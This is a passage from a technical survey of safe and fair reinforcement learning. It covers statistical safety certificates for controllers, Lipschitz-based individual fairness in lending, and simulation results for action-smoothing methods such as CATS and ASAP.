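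Cleaveland and colleagues also proved a bound on how much risk can rise from one system to another. If no run deviates by more than Δ between the two systems, the risk rises by at most Δ. A recursion like the earlier one for closed-loop errors can provide Δ, but in their experiments they measured the deviations in 5,000 pairs of runs. For controller 6, the largest deviation was 2.81 m, which raises the CVaR bound from 0.078 m to 2.89 m. Using the CVaR of the deviations instead of the maximum lowers the bound to 1.63 m, which is still about 16 times the directly estimated CVaR of 0.103 m.

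The better bound requires a subadditive risk measure, meaning that the risk of two combined losses never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. CVaR is subadditive, but VaR is not. Suppose two independent faults each cause a loss of 1 and each occur in 6 per cent of runs. The VaR of each at level 0.9 is 0, but at least one fault occurs in 11.6 per cent of runs, so the VaR of their sum is 1. The paper also applies the bound to VaR, although its theorem does not guarantee that the bound holds there.

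### Carrying evidence over to a new policy

Retraining normally invalidates earlier test results, because the new policy visits different states. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, found a way to keep part of the old evidence. Their method needs policies that choose actions at random. If the new policy is never more than r times as likely as the old one to choose any given action in any state, then a run of T steps is at most rᵀ times as likely under the new policy. Adding up all the runs that violate the requirement gives

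new violation probability ≤ rᵀ × old violation probability.

The bound requires no model of the machine and is known before the new policy first runs. SPoRt enforces it by adjusting the new policy's action distribution at every step to keep the ratio at or below r.

Cloete and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within 21 steps without entering a hazard. From about 10,000 runs of the old policy, they bounded its violation probability by 0.9 per cent, with a one-in-ten-million chance that the bound was wrong. At r = 1.12, the bound for the new policy was about 10 per cent, though the robot reached its goal only 2 per cent faster. At about r = 1.25, the bound reached 100 per cent and was useless. Over the same range, bounds from 1,000 test runs of the new policy stayed near 2.5 per cent.

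The exponent makes the method impractical for fast controllers. A one-minute run at 50 Hz has 3,000 steps, so the violation bound grows more than tenfold unless r is at most about 1.0008. Cloete and colleagues reduced their robot's control rate tenfold for this reason.

A probability ratio is also a much stricter measure of change than a distance. For a normally distributed action, r = 1.1 limits the shift in the mean command to less than a tenth of the action's standard deviation. If two deterministic policies differ at all, the ratio is infinite, even if both are smooth and the machine's motion hardly changes. A Wasserstein bound can use that similarity, but SPoRt can't.

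### Alternating search with checking

*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) builds the statistical test into the search for a policy. The program stores a set of scenarios, each with a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. It tries random changes to the network's weights and moves the weights in the direction that improves performance and reduces violations on these scenarios. A checker then tests the policy on newly sampled scenarios. If the policy fails any, the program adds them to the set and resumes the search. It stops when the checker finds no failures.

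The resulting certificate gives 99 per cent confidence that the policy violates a safety limit or falls below a stated reward in at most 1 per cent of scenarios. The proof covers a single call of the checker, but the program may call it many times and stops at the first success. If ten bad policies each had a 1 per cent chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing would be nearly 10 per cent. The actual test is stricter. Curcio and colleagues report well over 1,000 consecutive clean runs, and a policy with a failure rate above 1 per cent would achieve that less than once in 20,000 attempts.

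They ran the same checker, for safety only, on 25 publicly available policies for four simulated walking and hopping robots. Six passed, none for the humanoid. SMC-ES produced a passing policy for each of the four robots. Its humanoid policy also had a guaranteed reward of 12,240, higher than the average rewards reported for the ordinary learning algorithms in the comparison. With 1 per cent random noise on sensors and actuators, SMC-ES still produced a certified humanoid policy, with a guaranteed reward of 10,978.

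Curcio and colleagues say that this humanoid never falls, whatever its initial state. The certificate supports a weaker claim, because it is compatible with one fall in every hundred runs and covers only starting states drawn from the simulator's usual distribution. All the evidence comes from simulation, and they leave transfer to physical machines for future work.

The other drawback is the amount of computation required. Training the humanoid took about 17 hours on up to 1,000 processors, or roughly 10,900 processor-hours. The ordinary algorithms took between 5 and 20 hours on a single graphics processor.

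None of these certificates limits how fast the commands change. A developer could add such a limit by including the previous command in the state and counting any change above 0.2 as a violation. The test would then support a claim such as "at most one run in a hundred contains a jump", which an average penalty can't.

### Extending tested settings to untried ones

The methods so far allow failures during testing, which is acceptable in a simulator but may destroy a real robot. In *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025) search for better controller settings while trying to keep every experiment safe. Their algorithm, CoLSafe, needs at least one safe setting to start from and a Lipschitz constant that bounds how fast the safety margin can change as the settings change. This constant does not measure the policy's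 sensitivity to its observations.

If an experiment shows that setting a is at least m above the safety threshold, every setting within m/L of a is also safe. Baumann and colleagues used a Lipschitz bound of L = 1.75 in their experiments with a seven-jointed robot arm, so a margin of 0.35 means that all settings within 0.2 are safe. From the safe settings that might improve performance or enlarge the safe set, the algorithm tries the one whose outcome is most uncertain, then repeats the calculation from there. With high probability, every experiment is safe and the search ends close to the best setting it can reach safely. It may miss a better setting on the far side of an unsafe region.

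If the true constant is 3.5 instead of 1.75, the guarantee fails. At a distance of 0.2, the margin can fall by 0.7, from 0.35 to −0.35, so an experiment the algorithm classifies as safe may end in a collision. The algorithm is likely to pick such settings, because the ones that could enlarge the safe set tend to lie near its edge.

The wrong constant also makes the measurements look more reliable than they are. CoLSafe estimates the margin at a setting by averaging noisy measurements from other settings up to a distance λ away, and allows for an error of Lλ on top of the noise. With λ = 0.5, this allowance is 0.875, but it should be 1.75 if L is really 3.5. More experiments reduce the noise in the average but can't correct this error.

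A constant that is too high slows the search instead. With L = 17.5, the same margin of 0.35 guarantees safety only for settings within 0.02, and the search may never leave its starting point. Baumann and colleagues note that L can be approximated from data. Measurement noise aside, however, any error in an estimate from samples makes it too low, which is unsafe. A developer who relies on such an estimate should therefore add a generous margin to it, but the size of that margin is a judgement that the theorem doesn't cover.

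### Training under a risk limit

Risk-constrained training builds a limit on risk into the learning problem, for example by maximising reward while keeping the CVaR of the cost below a threshold. *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* presents an algorithm that provably converges to the best policy within such a limit, but only if there are finitely many states and actions. For robots with continuous states, the algorithm uses neural networks to estimate the cost distribution, and the proof no longer applies.

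A poor estimate of risk can make training settle on a policy that exceeds the cost limit. In the paper's experiments, a competing method earned the highest rewards on several tasks but exceeded the permitted cost. It estimated the risk separately in each state and averaged the results, which underestimates the overall risk. Suppose half the runs start in a state that always leads to a cost of 0, and half in one that always leads to a cost of 10. The CVaR over the worst half of runs is 0 for the first state and 10 for the second, which averages to 5, but the CVaR over the worst half of all runs together is 10.

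Learning with a chance constraint on a temporal-logic formula has similar limits. Wagner, Witzman and Ong's algorithm approaches the best permitted policy as experience grows without bound, but has no guarantee after any fixed number of trials.

A guarantee that holds from the first episode requires prior knowledge. In *Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching*, Lin, Yüksel and colleagues (2024) assume that the agent knows which moves are possible and which are very likely. They use this knowledge to construct a policy and calculate a lower bound on its probability of completing a task by a deadline. In each episode the agent chooses at random between this policy and a second one that is still learning to maximise reward. If the first policy succeeds 98 per cent of the time and nothing is known about the second, the agent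 has to use the first in at least 92 per cent of episodes to meet a required success rate of 90 per cent.

Training searches for a policy that appears to satisfy the limit, while verification estimates how large the risk of a fixed policy could be. The same runs can't be used for both without a correction for the selection. Suppose a developer trains 100 policies that each fail in 5 per cent of runs, and tests each one 20 times. About 36 of them will have no failures. The developer who picks one of these has learned almost nothing about its failure rate, and needs to freeze its weights and test it in new runs to find out.

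## Fairness as a Lipschitz condition

A lender that approves every applicant with a credit score of 600 or more and rejects everyone else gives opposite answers to two people who score 599 and 601. If they are alike in every way that matters for a loan, treating them differently violates individual fairness. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) expressed individual fairness as a Lipschitz condition in *Fairness Through Awareness*.

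Their condition applies to a decision rule M that may choose at random, so M(x) is a probability distribution over the possible outcomes for person x. A metric d states how far apart any two people are for the task in question. The rule is fair if

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

for every pair of people x and y, where D is a distance between distributions. With only two outcomes, approval and rejection, D can simply be the difference between the two people's approval probabilities.

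Many rules satisfy this condition, including one that rejects everybody. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the lender choose the fair rule with the lowest expected loss, which a computer can find efficiently by solving a linear program.

This is the usual Lipschitz inequality with the factor L absorbed into the metric. If d is a norm of the difference between two people's features, the methods for bounding a network's Lipschitz constant can also check fairness. But a bound chosen for sensor noise uses a distance based on the size of likely errors, which may have little to do with how similar two people are.

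Suppose a lender's network takes as input an applicant's scaled income, scaled debts, and a number that is 1 for one postcode district and 0 elsewhere. Its approval probability has a Lipschitz constant of 0.3, so small errors in the recorded income have little effect. However, the approval probabilities of two applicants with identical finances can differ by 0.3 if only one of them lives in that district. If the fairness metric ignores districts, the distance between these applicants is zero, and the lender must give them the same probability.

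A fair rule can also be very sensitive to errors. If the metric places someone who has defaulted once far from someone who never has, the lender may approve one and reject the other. A single wrong entry in a credit file could then reverse the decision.

### A loan example

Suppose the metric allows approval probabilities to differ by at most 0.01 for each point of difference in score. The probabilities for the applicants at 599 and 601 can then differ by at most 0.02. Moving from certain rejection to certain approval takes at least 100 points, for example from a probability of 0 at 550 to 1 at 650. In that example, the two applicants have probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51.

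This ramp costs the lender money. Suppose scores range evenly from 400 to 800, and a loan earns €1 on average for each point above 600 and loses €1 for each point below. The cutoff at 600 earns an average of €50 per applicant, and the ramp earns about €1.04 less. Halving the limit to 0.005 per point doubles the ramp's width and raises the cost to about €4.17. The cost quadruples because twice as many applicants fall within the ramp and the average mistake costs twice as much.

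The lender also has to decide each application at random, using the applicant's approval probability. If its software instead approves everyone whose probability is at least 0.5, the cutoff at 600 comes back.

Similar people can still get different decisions when the decisions are drawn at random. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* that the condition applies to the probabilities, not to the decisions themselves. If the lender draws separately for the applicants at 599 and 601, they get opposite decisions about half the time. The lender could instead draw one cutoff between 550 and 650 and use it for both. Each applicant's approval probability would stay the same, so the Lipschitz condition would be satisfied equally well, but they would get opposite decisions only 2 per cent of the time.

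### Differences between groups

The condition allows large differences in approval rates between groups. If everyone in one group scores 550 and everyone in another scores 650, the lender may reject the whole first group and approve the whole second group. Dwork and colleagues proved that if no two people are more than 1 apart under d, the largest difference in approval rates a fair rule can produce is the Wasserstein distance between the groups, the same distance used earlier to compare simulated and real runs. For example, if each member of one group has a counterpart in the other whose score differs by 10 points, the approval rates can differ by at most 0.1.

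Dwork and colleagues show how a hostile lender could exploit a large distance between groups. Suppose a minority makes up 100 of 1,000 people, and 90 of them have low credit scores, as do 90 of the other 900. The lender may show everyone with a low score the same advertisement, so it could choose one that drives them away. It would then lose 90 per cent of the minority but only 10 per cent of the majority, without treating any two similar people differently.

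Equal approval rates don't guarantee fairness either. A lender could approve the least creditworthy members of a minority and later use their defaults to justify rejecting the rest. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. The Lipschitz condition makes this strategy harder, because the lender cannot reject someone with certainty while approving a very similar person.

### Learning a fair rule from experience

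So far the lender has known how much each loan will earn. A lender that has to learn this faces a contextual bandit problem, in which it sees a person's features, chooses an action and observes only that action's result. So it never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

Xue and colleagues studied this problem with two actions, d features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and expected rewards that are linear in the features. If p(x) is the probability of choosing the first action for a person with features x, they require

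|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for all possible x and x′, in every round. An earlier formulation, in *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (2018), compares only the people whom the algorithm considers in the same round.

The best fair policy differs from the ordinary best policy only within a distance of 1/L of the boundary where the two actions are equally good. Xue and colleagues proved that, once L is large enough, the reward lost to fairness falls in proportion to 1/L², as in the loan example. The best fair policy within this zone depends on how the population is distributed there. If most applicants near the cutoff score slightly above 600, a ramp from 500 to 600 may earn more than one from 550 to 650, because the first ramp approves all of these applicants. The algorithm therefore has to learn this distribution, even if it already knows the rewards.

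This extra learning increases regret, the total expected reward lost relative to the best fair policy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret after T decisions grows as √T with up to three features and as T^((d−2)/(d−1)) with d features when d is four or more. For a million decisions, this gives 1,000 with three features, 10,000 with four and about 285,000 with twelve. Xue and colleagues also proved that no algorithm that is fair in every round can achieve a better worst-case rate when distance is the sum of the differences in each feature and L is a fixed number below 1.

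The worst case occurs only when the best policy varies along the boundary. In most of the simulations, the best policy was constant there, and regret grew roughly as √T even with four features. In a simulation designed to make the best policy vary along the boundary, regret grew with an exponent of about 0.65, close to the predicted 2/3.

Xue and colleagues also ran their algorithm on two real datasets, treating each prediction as an action. The Adult dataset has 43,303 census records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The Jobs dataset has 73,462 records, and the task is to predict whether a person is employed. After 32,768 predictions, a looser limit gave higher accuracy on both:

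| Dataset | Accuracy with L = 0.25 | Accuracy with L = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 74.31% | 76.76% |
| Jobs | 54.01% | 57.47% |

With L = 0.25, the probabilities for any two people can differ by at most 0.75, so the algorithm can't assign one person a probability of 0 and another a probability of 1. The distances between people come from three principal components, which are combinations of features that capture much of the variation in the data. These components weren't chosen to reflect which people deserve similar treatment, so the experiment measures how much accuracy is lost by requiring smoothness but can't show whether the predictions were fair.

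The guarantee also doesn't apply across rounds. In the runs of 32,768 predictions, the algorithm tossed a coin for each of the first 1,244 people and then switched to a learned policy. Two identical people, one before the switch and one after, could have probabilities of 0.5 and 1. Xue and colleagues leave fairness over time to future work.

### Decisions that change later decisions

A rejection can also affect a person's later applications. *Fairness with Dynamics* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019) models a bank whose rejections can reduce an applicant's ability to repay future loans, for instance because the applicant has to borrow elsewhere at a higher price.

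Small differences can then grow, as sensor errors can in a closed loop. Suppose each approval raises a person's score by 5 points and each rejection lowers it by 5. Under the cutoff at 600, applicants who start at 601 and 599 are at 651 and 549 after ten decisions, 102 points apart. Under the ramp from 550 to 650, the expected gap grows by 10% with each decision, from 2 points to about 5.2 after ten. The ramp slows the divergence considerably but doesn't stop it, even though every decision satisfies the limit of 0.01 per point.

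Most long-term measures of fairness compare groups. Wen and colleagues require the average benefit over time to be the same for a majority and a minority, with later benefits discounted. They proved that in some problems no policy can achieve this, and that in others the best policy has to choose at random. A fair lending policy always exists if the benefit is the offer of a loan, because the bank can offer loans to everyone with the same probability. In their loan simulations, an algorithm that ignored the effects of its decisions learned unfair policies.

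The way a measure combines periods can hide a large difference. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, give an example with a blue group and a red group:

| Period | Blue applicants approved | Red applicants approved |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 of 1 | 0 of 100 |
| Second | 100 of 100 | 1 of 1 |
| Both | 100 of 101 | 1 of 101 |

The approval rates are equal in each period, so a measure that adds up the differences from each period gives zero. Over both periods, however, the bank approved 99 per cent of blue applicants and 1 per cent of red ones. Xu and colleagues' measure, Equal Long-term Benefit Rate (ELBERT), includes this gap because it divides each group's total benefit by its total demand. The bias is the difference between the highest and lowest of these group rates, here 99/101 or about 0.98.

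Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, and a ratio of two sums does not have this form. Xu and colleagues showed how to compute the ratio's gradient and trained policies to maximise the return minus a multiple of the squared bias. In simulated lending, where they counted only applicants who would repay, they achieved a bias of 0.02, about an eighth of the bias produced by training for reward alone.

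The ratio can stay the same even as a group shrinks. A bank that approves 90 of 100 creditworthy applicants has the same approval rate as a bank that approves 9 of the 10 who remain after its earlier rejections. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and show that their method can include an extra term for demand. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) instead compares how much members of each group can expect their qualifications to improve.

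### Fairness between actions

Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, compare actions instead of people. Their rule forbids the learner from choosing one action with higher probability than another unless the first action's long-term value Q is higher. In hiring, a firm may not favour one group of applicants over another unless hiring from the favoured group is better for the firm in the long run.

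Jabbari and colleagues' rule can conflict with the Lipschitz condition. In the loan example, the rule allows the lender to approve everyone above 600 and reject everyone below, because the lender always takes the more profitable action. At exactly 600, both actions are equally good, so the rule requires equal probabilities. A ramp from 500 to 600 satisfies the Lipschitz condition but breaks the rule, since it approves someone who scores 590 with probability 0.9 even though the lender expects to lose money on the loan.

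The rule is easy to satisfy once the learner knows the values, but it can make learning them extremely slow. Jabbari and colleagues prove this with a row of states in which moving right leads to the next state and moving left leads back to the start. The last state gives either the same reward as the others or twice as much. Until the learner has seen that reward, the two actions might be equally good, so it has to choose between them with equal probability. With 20 states, it needs 19 moves to the right in a row, which takes about a million steps on average, while an unrestricted learner could reach the last state in 19 steps.

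Allowing small differences in probability does not remove this exponential growth. Jabbari and colleagues therefore allow the learner to favour an action that is only slightly worse. Their algorithm for this weaker rule, Fair-E³, needs a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of states but exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This exponential growth is also unavoidable, and with two actions and γ = 0.99 it is of the order of 2¹⁰⁰.

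In bandit problems, where actions do not change later states, a similar requirement slows learning much less. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) requires equal probabilities for options that the learner cannot yet tell apart using the data. It proves that this requirement raises the best achievable growth in regret from log T to log² T.

### Comparing several runs

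An LTL or STL formula describes a single run, so it can't express the requirement that two people get similar outcomes. HyperLTL adds the phrases "for every run" and "there is a run" to LTL, so a formula can relate several runs. For the loan example, a developer could require that for every pair of runs, if the two applicants start at most 2 points apart, their scores always stay within 10 points of each other.

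The cutoff at 600 violates this formula because after one decision the applicants who started at 599 and 601 have scores of 594 and 606. The ramp from 550 to 650 violates it too, since separate random draws can produce the same pair of decisions. HyperLTL compares the runs themselves, whereas the Lipschitz condition compares only decision probabilities.

*HYPRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) trains policies to satisfy HyperLTL formulas. In one example, a firefighting robot and a medical robot move on a grid. For every path the firefighter takes, the medic must have a path that reaches all the victims, keeps the two robots within two cells of each other, and enters a burning cell only after the firefighter has put out the fire.

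Their method, HypRL, first replaces "there is a path" with a function that maps the firefighter's path to one for the medic. It then calculates a robustness degree for the pair of runs and uses it as the training reward. In the loan formula, a pair of runs that start 2 points apart and never differ by more than 7 would have a margin of 3 points. As with STL rewards, a high average does not guarantee that every pair of runs satisfies the formula.

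### Another meaning of fairness in temporal logic

In temporal logic, "fairness" often means that if something is possible often enough, it eventually happens. Dwork and colleagues mention a version from distributed computing, in which a process that keeps trying to make progress must eventually succeed. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express this as "if the request occurs again and again, the response occurs again and again".

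This kind of fairness allows very unequal treatment. Suppose applicants reapply every month and their scores stay the same. Under the ramp from 550 to 650, someone who scores 551 has a 1 per cent chance of approval each time. The bank will, with probability 1, approve that person again and again, so it meets the temporal requirement, but the average wait is more than eight years. Someone who scores 650 never waits. Conversely, a bank that rejects everyone treats similar people identically but violates the temporal requirement.

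### Who chooses the metric

The loan example assumes that a difference of 10 points means the same for everyone. Dwork and colleagues call justifying the metric one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They expect a regulator to impose a metric or a civil rights organisation to propose one, because they do not trust the lender to choose it. They also want the metric to be public and open to revision.

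*Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) supports the aim of imposing the metric from outside, but asks what it means for two people to be similar. It also mentions an alternative that relies on a human arbiter. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) objects that the people who set the policy would have to define the metric, which is not simple, and that people similar for one purpose may not be similar for another.

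The disagreement matters most when groups have different scores. Suppose one group scores 100 points lower because its members have had less access to credit. One regulator could decide that 550 in this group is equivalent to 650 in the other. The ramp from 550 to 650 would then be as unfair as possible, because it gives people at zero distance from each other approval probabilities of 0 and 1. Another regulator might believe that a given score predicts repayment equally well in both groups, and so keep the original metric and accept the same ramp. Measuring the ramp's smoothness can't settle this disagreement.

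Dwork and colleagues describe this kind of adjustment as one way to carry out affirmative action. Another is to require equal approval rates across the groups and apply the Lipschitz condition strictly only within each group. Two people from different groups may then be treated differently even if they are similar under the original metric.

The scale of the metric is also a choice. If scores run from 300 to 850 and the metric allows approval probabilities to differ by only 0.001 per point, no two applicants' probabilities can differ by more than 0.55. To approve applicants who score 850 with certainty, the lender must approve those who score 300 at least 45 per cent of the time.

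Some researchers try to learn the metric from examples. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) observes that the right metric will often not be a simple function of the features available to the learner. Its method uses similarity judgements for a limited number of pairs. Because a sample can't guarantee fairness for every pair, the method guarantees only that similar groups of people, from a collection specified in advance, get similar treatment. In *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, the algorithm gets feedback from a "fairness oracle" on the probabilities it has just used, but the algorithm can't avoid every small violation. Both methods still depend on someone's judgement of which people are similar, so a different judge could lead to a different rule.

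## Simulation experiments on smooth policies

Most of the evidence that smoothing methods work comes from a small set of simulated machines. Researchers train one policy with a reinforcement learning algorithm and another with the same algorithm plus a smoothing method. They then compare the two policies on return, which measures how well each did its task, and on a smoothness score, which measures how much its commands oscillated. Some also add random errors to the observations and repeat the comparison.

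The tasks usually come from Gymnasium, a public collection of test problems. In Hopper, Walker and Ant, the policy moves a figure with one, two or four legs forward. In LunarLander it lands a spacecraft, in Pendulum it swings a rod upright and holds it there, and in Reacher it moves a two-jointed arm to a target. The usual base algorithms are PPO, SAC and TD3. PPO and SAC train policies that choose actions at random around a mean, while TD3 trains a deterministic policy and adds noise only for exploration. Results depend on the random numbers used in training, so researchers typically repeat each run with 5 to 20 seeds.

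### What the smoothness score measures

The smoothness score is proportional to the average of amplitude times frequency over the sine waves that make up a policy's commands. Engineers had previously looked for a tall peak at a high frequency in the spectrum. Mysore and colleagues found that the commands of neural network controllers did not always have a clear peak and sometimes oscillated at frequencies across the spectrum, so they averaged over all frequencies.

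A constant command scores zero. A swing of amplitude 0.5 once a second contributes as much as a swing of amplitude 0.1 five times a second, because amplitude times frequency is 0.5 in both cases. Halving every command halves the score, so a policy can improve its score by issuing smaller commands that oscillate just as fast.

The score also does not reflect when the changes happen. By the formula, a 1,000-step run with a single jump from −1 to +1 in the middle scores about the same as a run with random jitter of standard deviation 0.05 at every step. An engineer who needs to rule out jumps has to inspect the commands directly.

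A very low score can mean that the policy has stopped doing its task. Ko and colleagues trained Hopper policies with TD3 and several ways of adding a temporal penalty. Without smoothing, the average return was 3,604 and the score was 3.061. When they added a strong smoothing gradient directly to the ordinary one, the score fell to 0.053, but the return fell to 317. Their own method, DAMPER, first removes the part of the smoothing gradient that opposes the ordinary gradient, and it achieved a return of 3,078 with a score of 0.240.

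### Spatial smoothing from a temporal penalty

Ahn and colleagues tested whether a temporal penalty is enough by itself. Their method, CATS (Conditioning for Action using only Temporal Smoothness), penalises the squared difference between the actions in consecutive states. Earlier researchers usually added a spatial penalty, because a temporal penalty compares only states along the machine's own path, while sensor noise can shift the measured state in any direction.

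Ahn and colleagues proved that the temporal penalty also limits some differences across paths. Let s′ be a state that the machine can reach from several others, and let u and v be two independent draws from the states that precede it. Define

L_T = E‖π(s) − π(s′)‖² and L_S = E‖π(u) − π(v)‖²,

where E is the average over training data. Then L_S ≤ 2L_T.

The proof treats each s′ separately. Let m be the mean action over the states that precede s′. The average squared distance between those actions and π(s′) is their variance plus ‖m − π(s′)‖². The average squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance. Averaging over s′ gives

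L_T = ½L_S + E‖m − π(s′)‖²,

and the last term can't be negative.

For example, suppose two states are equally likely to precede s′, and the policy's actions in those states are 0.1 and 0.5. If its action at s′ is 0.3, the temporal penalty is 0.2² = 0.04. Two independent draws of the preceding state give actions that differ by 0.4 half the time, so L_S is 0.4²/2 = 0.08, twice the penalty. Training moves both actions towards the action at s′, which also brings them closer to each other.

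The theorem covers only states that can lead to the same next state. To connect this to spatial smoothness, Ahn and colleagues assume that neighbouring states usually share many possible next states, but this overlap can be small. If every next state has only one possible predecessor, u and v are always the same state, so L_S is zero for any policy, however steep, and the bound gives no information about noise.

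They checked the effect on Hopper and Walker by collecting between 5.3 and 9.9 million transitions for each policy. Because no two next states match exactly, they grouped transitions with nearly the same next state and compared the actions that preceded them. With groups of four, CATS reduced the average squared difference between these actions from 0.384 to 0.006 on Hopper with PPO, and from 0.253 to 0.028 on Walker with SAC. They also directly measured how much observation noise changed the policies' actions. CATS policies were about as insensitive to noise as those from several methods with an explicit spatial penalty, except on LunarLander with SAC.

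If the effect is too weak, a developer can increase the overlap by adding noise to the next state inside the penalty. In tests on LunarLander and Pendulum, this noise made the policies less sensitive but lowered their returns. Explicit spatial penalties have the same trade-off.

### The CATS results

CATS raises the weight of its penalty steadily from zero to a final value λ during training, so that the policy can learn the task before it has to become smooth. On Ant with SAC, the unsmoothed policy had a return of 3,656. A constant weight lowered the return to 2,572 at λ and 3,129 at λ/2, while the rising weight increased it to 4,251. Constant λ produced a smoother policy than the rising weight, with a score of 0.290 against 0.557 (lower is smoother).

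The main experiment covered five tasks and two base algorithms, with ten training runs for each combination. The table gives the averages without smoothing and with CATS.

| Task | PPO return | PPO score | SAC return | SAC score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,411 → 2,973 | 1.464 → 0.127 | 3,656 → 4,251 | 2.286 → 0.557 |
| Hopper | 2,658 → 3,002 | 1.162 → 0.222 | 2,656 → 3,046 | 1.507 → 0.259 |
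| Walker | 3,510 → 4,071 | 1.682 → 0.407 | 4,189 → 4,714 | 1.268 → 0.419 |
| LunarLander | 221 → 227 | 0.209 → 0.194 | 276 → 278 | 0.424 → 0.196 |
| Pendulum | −218 → −184 | 0.469 → 0.343 | −149.3 → −149.0 | 0.984 → 0.291 |

The smoothness score fell by 63.2 per cent on average. The reduction ranged from 7 per cent on LunarLander with PPO, where the original policy was already fairly smooth, to 91 per cent on Ant with PPO. Average return did not fall in any of the ten cases, but most of the increases are uncertain. On Hopper with PPO, for instance, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are 3,002 ± 488 with CATS and 2,658 ± 685 without it. The results are good evidence that CATS did not reduce return much, but weaker evidence that it increased return.

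CATS had the lowest score in nine of the ten cases, but it had a tuning advantage over four of the other methods. Ahn and colleagues tuned CATS and LipsNet++ for these experiments, choosing the smoothest setting whose return stayed within the uncertainty of the unsmoothed policy's return. For CAPS, L2C2, ASAP and Grad-CAPS (the method of *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*), they reused settings from the ASAP study.

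The LipsNet++ results come from its competitors, who tried eight combinations of settings that its designers had used on other tasks. On Pendulum with PPO, LipsNet++ had a return of −671, compared with −218 without smoothing. Pendulum is an easy task, so such a poor result may mean that none of the eight combinations suited it.

Ahn and colleagues made a fairer comparison by holding smoothness fixed. They trained Hopper and Walker policies with only the temporal part of CAPS, only its spatial part, or LipsNet++, and varied the penalty strength. They then compared the returns of policies whose smoothness scores were within 10 per cent of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. Returns were similar under moderate smoothing, but the temporal penalty preserved much more return under strong smoothing. This is better evidence for a temporal penalty than the main table, because it doesn't depend on one choice of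 weight for each method.

In the noise tests, every component of the observation received an independent random error at every step, up to a fraction σ of that component's usual standard deviation. On both Hopper and Walker, CATS was smoother and had a higher return than the unsmoothed policy at every noise level up to σ = 0.5. On Hopper with SAC, its return still fell from 3,046 without noise to 1,846 at σ = 0.5, while the unsmoothed policy's return fell from 2,656 to 1,114. On Walker with PPO, however, CAPS was smoother than CATS from σ = 0.3 upwards, the range where an explicit spatial penalty should help most.

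### From the simulated arm to the real one

Ahn and colleagues also trained PPO policies for a robot arm in the Isaac Lab simulator and ran them on a physical Franka Research 3. In the Reach task, the end of the arm had to stay within 5 or 10 cm of a target for one second. In Place Cube, the arm had to put down a cube within 5 cm of a target. The physical tests used 36 targets for Reach and 10 for Place Cube.

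| Test | No smoothing | CAPS | CATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach within 5 cm, simulated | 88.5% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Reach within 5 cm, real | 2.8% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Reach within 10 cm, real | 8.3% | 50.0% | 72.2% |
| Place Cube, simulated | 99.3% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| Place Cube, real | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Smoothness score on Reach, real | 6.104 | 0.081 | 0.105 |
| Smoothness score on Place Cube, real | 0.977 | 0.094 | 0.088 |

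Smoothing clearly helped on Reach, where the unsmoothed arm oscillated too much to stay near its target. It made less difference on Place Cube, where the arm only had to move to the target and release the cube. Smooth commands did not make the real arm accurate, however. Both smoothed policies came within 5 cm of almost every target in the simulator, but on the real arm CATS did so for 6 of 36 targets and CAPS for none. The policies were trained without domain randomization, the common practice of varying the simulator's physics during training so that a policy can cope with differences on the real machine.

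The comparison between CATS and CAPS is less certain. Ahn and colleagues deployed only the policy with the best simulation success rate for each method, so the gap between 72 and 50 per cent could reflect the particular policies more than the methods. On Place Cube, CAPS had one more success than CATS.

### Two other ways to improve the penalty

ASAP, which Kwak and Hwang published in January 2026, keeps a spatial penalty but applies it only to states that could have followed the same previous state. On six Gymnasium tasks, it lowered the smoothness score by an average of 43.3 per cent with PPO and 27.9 per cent with SAC. The largest reduction was on Hopper with PPO, where the score fell from 1.709 to 0.179 and the return fell from 2,902 to 2,691.

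ASAP also includes the temporal penalty from Grad-CAPS, and that penalty produced most of the improvement on Hopper. It alone lowered the score from 1.709 to 0.241, and adding the new spatial penalty lowered it to 0.179. On Walker, the same two steps lowered the score from 1.764 to 0.541 and then to 0.345. These figures agree with the CATS finding that temporal penalties account for most of the improvement, although on Walker the spatial penalty contributed noticeably and the return also rose.

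Kwak and Hwang also trained ASAP policies for four robot tasks in Isaac Lab, with observation noise and randomised physics. On a reaching task with a simulated Franka arm, ASAP reduced the score by 31 per cent and the average position error from 0.90 to 0.62 cm. On a cube-lifting task, it reduced the score from 2.315 to 0.926, but the spread of returns between training runs doubled. Kwak and Hwang think smoothing restricted exploration, so that some runs never learned the task properly. They also warn that strong noise enlarges the set of states ASAP treats as similar, which can weaken its spatial penalty.

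In June 2026, Kobayashi and Yamanaka revised L2C2, the method Kobayashi had introduced in 2022, because it often smoothed policies very little. They identified three faults:

- L2C2 gives less weight to test points far from the current state, measuring distance by the component that moved most. With 30 components, the largest of 30 random displacements averages 97 per cent of the maximum, so nearly every point got almost the minimum weight. The new version rescales the distance.
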